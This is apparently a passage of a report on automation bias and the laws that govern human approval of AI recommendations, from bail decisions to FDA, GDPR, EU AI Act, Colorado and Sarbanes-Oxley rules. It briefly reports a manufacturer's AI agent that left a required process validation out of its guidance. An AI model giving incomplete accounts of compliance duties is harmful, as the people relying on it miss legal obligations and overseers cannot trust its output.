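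If a recommendation only conveys information about risk, it should not change judges' decisions, because they could already hear the risk level. If it lets a judge say that she followed the state's advice, the defendant's misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested again) has less serious consequences for her, and she should require money bail less often.

Albright compared about 131,000 initial bail decisions from before and after the change, leaving out offences for which the same law had changed the rules on arrest. Before the change, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half from the original 31%.

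She then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, whose scores were almost the same. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But a gap of 6.5 points existed before the law, partly because the label changed from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off. The remaining 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate just above the cut-off.

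The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this complicates the comparison. To estimate how often they already did, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40%. Judges also became more lenient towards people with no risk factors who were accused of minor offences, even though the label "low risk" gave them no new information.

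This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. The evidence about blame is weaker, because Albright did not measure what judges expected to happen to them after a mistake. The judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's policy, or because overriding it took a little more effort. An AI vendor's recommendation also offers less protection than advice written into state law.

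Following recommendations more often can improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Changes in first decisions also don't always affect the final outcome. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms using recommendation tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

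An approver who expects less blame for following the AI could check less, as well as change her verdict. In the effort model, a request with a 1% chance of a fault is worth checking because the check saves the finance reviewer $30 on average and costs her $20. If she expects her manager to halve the penalty for a mistake that the AI also made, the check saves her only $15, so she stops checking even if the AI hasn't reduced the number of faults.

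### Whether accountability leads to more checking

The opposite approach is to make approvers answer for their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this after finding high rates of automation bias in simulated flight tasks. In one of the earlier experiments, described in Skitka's NASA report, students followed an average of 3.92 out of 6 wrong instructions from an automated aid, although they knew their gauges were always right. They even underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

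*Accountability and automation bias* (2000) reports that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts this result with the unreliable effect of knowing more about AI. Both kinds of accountability rewarded getting the answer right. A manager who holds reviewers accountable for speed instead gives them a reason to check less.

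*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Their earlier *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) describes the same pattern among students and pilots who felt answerable for how they used the automation. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, but it may also be that careful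 people are more likely to feel accountable. An experimenter's instructions may add little for pilots because they already know they will have to explain an accident. The reminder of responsibility in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, which had no clear effect, may likewise have added little.

Accountability can also push people towards the choice that is easiest to defend. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A research review, Hall (2015), lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the possible harms of accountability.

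Faults were common in the flight experiments, at least 6 in every 100 events, but at the payroll company only about one in 500 requests that pass the AI is faulty. A manager there who asks questions only after a failure will hardly ever ask any. The manager could instead pick a few approvals at random each month and ask the reviewer what she looked at. The reviewer would then have to account for how she checks requests, whether or not the approval was correct.

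### Ways of dividing responsibility

No experiment seems to have compared ways of dividing responsibility in a sign-off chain, so the likely effects in the table are inferred from the incentives each arrangement creates.

| Who answers | What it encourages approvers to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The last signatory | Earlier approvers leave problems to her, and she asks for more assurances | She can't repeat every specialist's review |
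| Each approver, for a defined question | Read the evidence on that question and record what it shows | Nobody may own a problem that falls between questions |
| The process owner | Report impossible workloads and confusing screens | Approvers may feel that mistakes are someone else's problem |
| The AI's supplier | Rely on the AI, since someone else pays for its mistakes | The supplier may flag too much or exclude liability in its contract |
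| The organisation as a whole | Admit mistakes, but with little personal reason to look for faults | Nobody in particular has to change anything |

Sharing the consequences equally can remove the reason to check even without AI. In the effort model, before the company buys the AI, a $20 check is worth $60 to a reviewer who bears the whole loss from a missed fault. If four signatories share that loss, the check is worth only $15 to each, less than it costs, so each has a financial reason to skip it, in addition to any social loafing.

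Holding only the organisation responsible can also make it harder to learn from a failure. Thompson discusses the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of names would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson accepts that this was an understandable political choice, but argues that a report without individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials. A company that records the payroll failure as a "process issue" may learn just as little from it.

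Holding the AI's supplier responsible is reasonable for what the supplier controls, such as whether its summaries include an auditor's serious findings. It is less reasonable if the company used the product for decisions the supplier had warned against. Microsoft, for example, warns against using its AI for high-stakes approvals. A supplier that pays for wrong approvals but not for false alarms also has an incentive to flag almost everything, which would leave reviewers with more warnings than they could read.

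For a large contract, the most sensible arrangement combines several of these. Each reviewer answers for one written question, and the director answers for whether the questions cover the main risks. The process owner answers for the workload, the screens and the regular testing of the AI. The supplier answers for the performance it promised. The company compensates the people harmed without making them wait while it settles who was responsible.

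After the payroll theft, the security reviewer would have to explain why she didn't open the auditor's report. If she answers that she had sixty files that day and the screen showed only the AI's summary, the process owner would have to explain the workload and the screen design.

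## What laws and regulators require of the human approver

If an approver has completed her training and has the authority to reject any request, but accepts every AI recommendation in ten seconds, whether she or her employer breaks the law depends on what she is approving. Some rules require a person to approve, others depend on whether she genuinely reviewed the request, and others hold a named person, often someone senior to her, responsible for the result.

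Most of these rules would not apply to the $180,000 payroll contract, because laws on automated decisions mainly protect people, such as job applicants and borrowers, rather than software vendors. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires an employer to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees that they will protect its employees' data, but it doesn't prescribe how the security reviewer should read an auditor's report.

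### Drug makers and the quality unit

US drug regulations require approval by people. Under 21 CFR 211.22, every drug maker must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products. The unit must also approve or reject any procedure or specification that affects drug quality, and it has the authority to review production records for errors.

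In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this rule to documents that AI had written. The FDA sent *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic products that had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA said Purolea had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance, and had violated 211.22(c) by failing to do so.

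Purolea had also sold products without process validation, which shows that a production process reliably gives the intended result. When investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA calls this overreliance on AI, but the letter documents missing review and does not prove automation bias. Proving it would require evidence that Purolea's staff would have looked up the rules themselves without the AI. The company also released products without testing them for microbes and failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release, and the investigator saw insects and filth in the building. A company that skipped those checks might well have skipped others even without AI.

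The letter also cites Purolea for relying on certificates in which suppliers reported their own tests of ingredients. US rules allow this if the drug maker runs at least one identity test itself and confirms at intervals that the supplier's results are reliable, which Purolea had not done. A company could treat AI recommendations similarly, by verifying one essential fact in every case and auditing the rest periodically. The FDA's demand to Purolea is stricter. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses to comply with manufacturing rules.

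In the European Union, a named expert called the Qualified Person must certify each batch of medicine before release. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a new section on AI in its manufacturing guidelines, for consultation. The draft would keep generative AI, including large language models, out of critical manufacturing uses, but it has no force until the Commission adopts a final version.

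For other AI models that advise a human operator, the draft Annex 22 would require the manufacturer to monitor the operator's training and consistency of performance, as for any manual task. If the manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output, it would have to keep records of those checks. In critical processes, the person might have to check every output. The draft comes closer than 211.22 to requiring evidence that the approver can do the job in practice.

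### Human involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

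A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities warned companies against inventing human involvement to avoid the rule. If an employee routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

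The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency disclosed only general information. It argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan almost every time the score was poor. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection. The bank could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, would not have had to if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision.

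After SCHUFA, the company that supplies a recommendation may legally be the decision-maker, even if several bank employees sign afterwards. But the Court did not specify how much independent work the employees must do before they no longer rely strongly on the recommendation. If the score is accurate, a high rate of agreement doesn't settle whether their reliance is strong.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. A decision there now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

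California has a more detailed test, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, the state's rules cover technology that makes a significant decision about someone without human involvement. A reviewer's involvement counts only if she meets three conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
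3. She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The ten-second approver meets the first and third conditions but almost certainly not the second. Failing the second doesn't make her approval illegal, but it brings her employer's software within the rules. The employer must then tell people about the software in advance and explain on request how it used the output. It must also let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, including one for certain hiring tools. An employer that did none of this because it believed a human was deciding would be in breach. The California rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

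### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people are creditworthy.

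Article 26 applies to the organisations that use these systems. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

These duties mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. An employer can appoint a qualified person, train her and give her the power to override, and she may still never open a file. Green criticised this weakness in government oversight policies. The duty to provide support helps if regulators take it to include enough time, but Article 26 sets no minimum amount.

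The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Requiring separate checks is consistent with the Berlin results on blind review, although two people who see the same match score can still make the same mistake.

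Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for those uses until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Whether employers must comply before then depends on the final form of that amendment. The GDPR applies in the meantime, so a postponement would not free employers to let software reject applicants on its own.

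### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado assumes that a recommendation mattered unless the employer shows otherwise. The law it passed in 2026 covers job applicants who live in the state, as well as people seeking loans, housing and other important services. It applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

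An employer could claim that its recruiter glanced at a score and then ignored it, and a rejected applicant would have no way to check. The attorney general adopted rules on this point on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter that quotes the adopted text, reports that Rule 6.2 presumes the tool influenced the decision if it produces an output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision.

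The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists evidence that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, "had the time reasonably necessary" for that review, and had the authority and expertise to do it. A decision that departed from the AI's output also counts as evidence.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply picks whoever the AI ranked first and considers no other information, the employer cannot rebut it.

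The state changed the rule while consulting on it. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions. In both, the presumption applied only if the decision was consistent with the AI's output. One version would have accepted proof that the reviewer recorded her own judgement before seeing the output. In the other, the test was whether she had analysed other substantial information and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis. The October draft used the second approach.

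Business groups objected to the October draft's condition that the decision match the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the condition confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who reaches the AI's conclusion on her own would trigger the presumption, so it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

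Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little, but the employer can rebut the presumption with its logs, files and interview notes, which an applicant doesn't have. The presumption is also a reasonable starting point given the evidence from Kentucky, where a recommendation changed judges' decisions although it gave them little new information about risk.

Departing from the AI's output does not prove that a reviewer judged independently either. A reviewer's score can differ from the AI's and still be anchored on it, and a reviewer could override a few recommendations at random without reading any files.

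The notice points to a larger gap in the law, which excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review in administrative processing. If an AI leaves a qualification out of its summary of an application, a recruiter could miss it, just as the payroll reviewers missed the unencrypted backups.

### What happens after a rejection

If Colorado's law covers a hiring tool, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. Staney reports that if the applicant requests a human review of the decision, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review.

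Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the new reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer also needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help, and protection from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers.

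Under the draft, the reviewer should also work out what kind of review could change the result. In its example, a property company refuses to renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The software counted past violations of the rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the software would be pointless because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence.

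Under the draft, employers must provide this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", which depends on factors including the harm to the person, the cost, the size of the business and the availability of qualified reviewers. A review is presumed reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but xAI has sued over it. The attorney general has agreed not to enforce it until a court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Enforcement will then apply only to violations that occur more than 14 days after the ruling. As of early December, the rules were adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers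 the tool, not whether the employer discriminated.

### Executives and senior managers

Financial rules rely more on a named person who answers for the result. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management.

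Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give its own opinion. An approval step for large payments is often one of these controls. The auditor examines whether the step is well designed, whether it operates as described, and whether the approver has the authority and competence to perform it properly. To do this, the auditor must observe the approver's work, inspect documents or repeat the check, rather than rely only on what the approver says.

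Suppose the written control requires the approver to compare each invoice with the contract. If she accepts the AI's recommendation without opening the contract, the control isn't operating as described, even if every invoice was correct. The auditor would call this a deficiency. It becomes a material weakness, which the company must disclose, if there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts would be missed. Other controls, such as a monthly comparison of payments with budgets, might catch such an error.

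An approver does not commit an offence under these sections of Sarbanes-Oxley by being careless. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification was wilful. But an executive who did not know that the approver was approving items in ten seconds would not have knowingly certified a false report. The law therefore affects the approver indirectly, by giving executives and auditors a reason to find out what she does.

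The UK's senior managers regime assigns responsibility more directly. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Each senior manager needs approval from a regulator and has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her only if it proves that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

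At a UK bank, the head of consumer lending might be held responsible for a process that approved loans despite signs that borrowers couldn't repay. Her defence would be weak if she received a monthly report showing a median review time of ten seconds and did nothing. It would be much stronger if she had sensible checks in place but her staff hid the figures from her.

The approver has her own duties, since most staff at these firms must act with "due skill, care and diligence". The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, considers an employee in breach only if her conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. An approver with sixty files a day and a manager who criticises delays therefore has a better defence than one with six files.

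Some financial officials doubt that the burden should fall on the human approver. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

The advantage of making a senior manager answer for the whole process is that she can change the workload, test the AI or automate routine cases, while an approver can only decide the current file. But this accountability improves decisions only if the manager learns how well the checks work. A manager who sees only approval rates may be as badly informed as an approver who sees only a green tick.

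### Ten seconds under each rule

The table applies the rules to the same approver in different jobs. In every case she has the necessary authority and training.

| Her job and the rule | Does her habit breach it? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing drug batches in the US (21 CFR 211.22) | Yes, if she did not review the batch record | The length of the record beside the times at which she opened and signed it |
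| Checking an AI's output in an EU medicine factory (draft Annex 22) | Probably, if adopted, since the factory must monitor her performance | Missing records of her checks, or poor results when someone repeats them |
| Approving payments at a listed US company (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Her control fails, but she commits no offence | The written control beside the documents she opened |
| Approving loans at a UK bank (senior managers regime) | Possibly by her, and by her senior manager if the bank broke a rule that reasonable steps would have prevented | Her workload, and the warnings her manager received |
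| Screening job applicants in the EU (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Not by itself, once the duties apply | The developer's instructions, and the time and support her employer gave her |
| Refusing loans in the EU (GDPR, Article 22) | The lender is in breach if no exception applies or it gives no safeguards | Refusals that follow the score without any use of other information |
| Rejecting job applicants in California | The employer is in breach if it omits notices or other rights it owes them | No sign that she analysed anything but the output |
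| Rejecting job applicants in Colorado | The employer is in breach if it omits the required notice, explanation or review | The employer's inability to show time spent on other evidence |

In the last three rows, a ten-second approval mainly changes the legal status of the decision rather than breaking a rule. Where the law allows software to make these decisions, the employer or lender can comply by admitting that the software effectively decides and giving people the rights that apply to such decisions. Some may find this cheaper than ensuring that a person properly reviews every case.

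Timing data would be strong evidence in most of these cases. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, an approver can read about 40 words in ten seconds. That might cover an account number and a matching bank letter, but not a job application or a batch record. An investigator would also have to rule out that the approver had read the file earlier, on paper or in another system.

Her perfect record of agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose she accepted 500 recommendations in a row. If the AI was right 97% of the time, a reviewer who caught every mistake would have disagreed about 15 times on average, and would have had about a 1 in 4 million chance of agreeing every time. If the AI was right 99.8% of the time, the same reviewer would have disagreed about once on average, and would have had a 37% chance of agreeing every time. So the record is strong evidence against her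 only if someone has measured the AI's accuracy independently of her decisions.

The burden of proof can decide cases where the logs are inconclusive. In Colorado the employer has to rebut the presumption, and under the GDPR a company must be able to show that it complies. In the UK, the regulator has to prove that a senior manager did not take reasonable steps. With the same incomplete log, a Colorado employer could remain subject to the rules while a British senior manager avoided a penalty.

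An approver who keeps each file open for four minutes while she answers email would look much better under all these rules. Sincere effort may not be enough either, as with the Berlin students who followed a robot. Planted test cases would expose both problems, but none of these rules expressly requires them. The draft Annex 22 comes closest, because it would require a manufacturer to show that the operator performs consistently.
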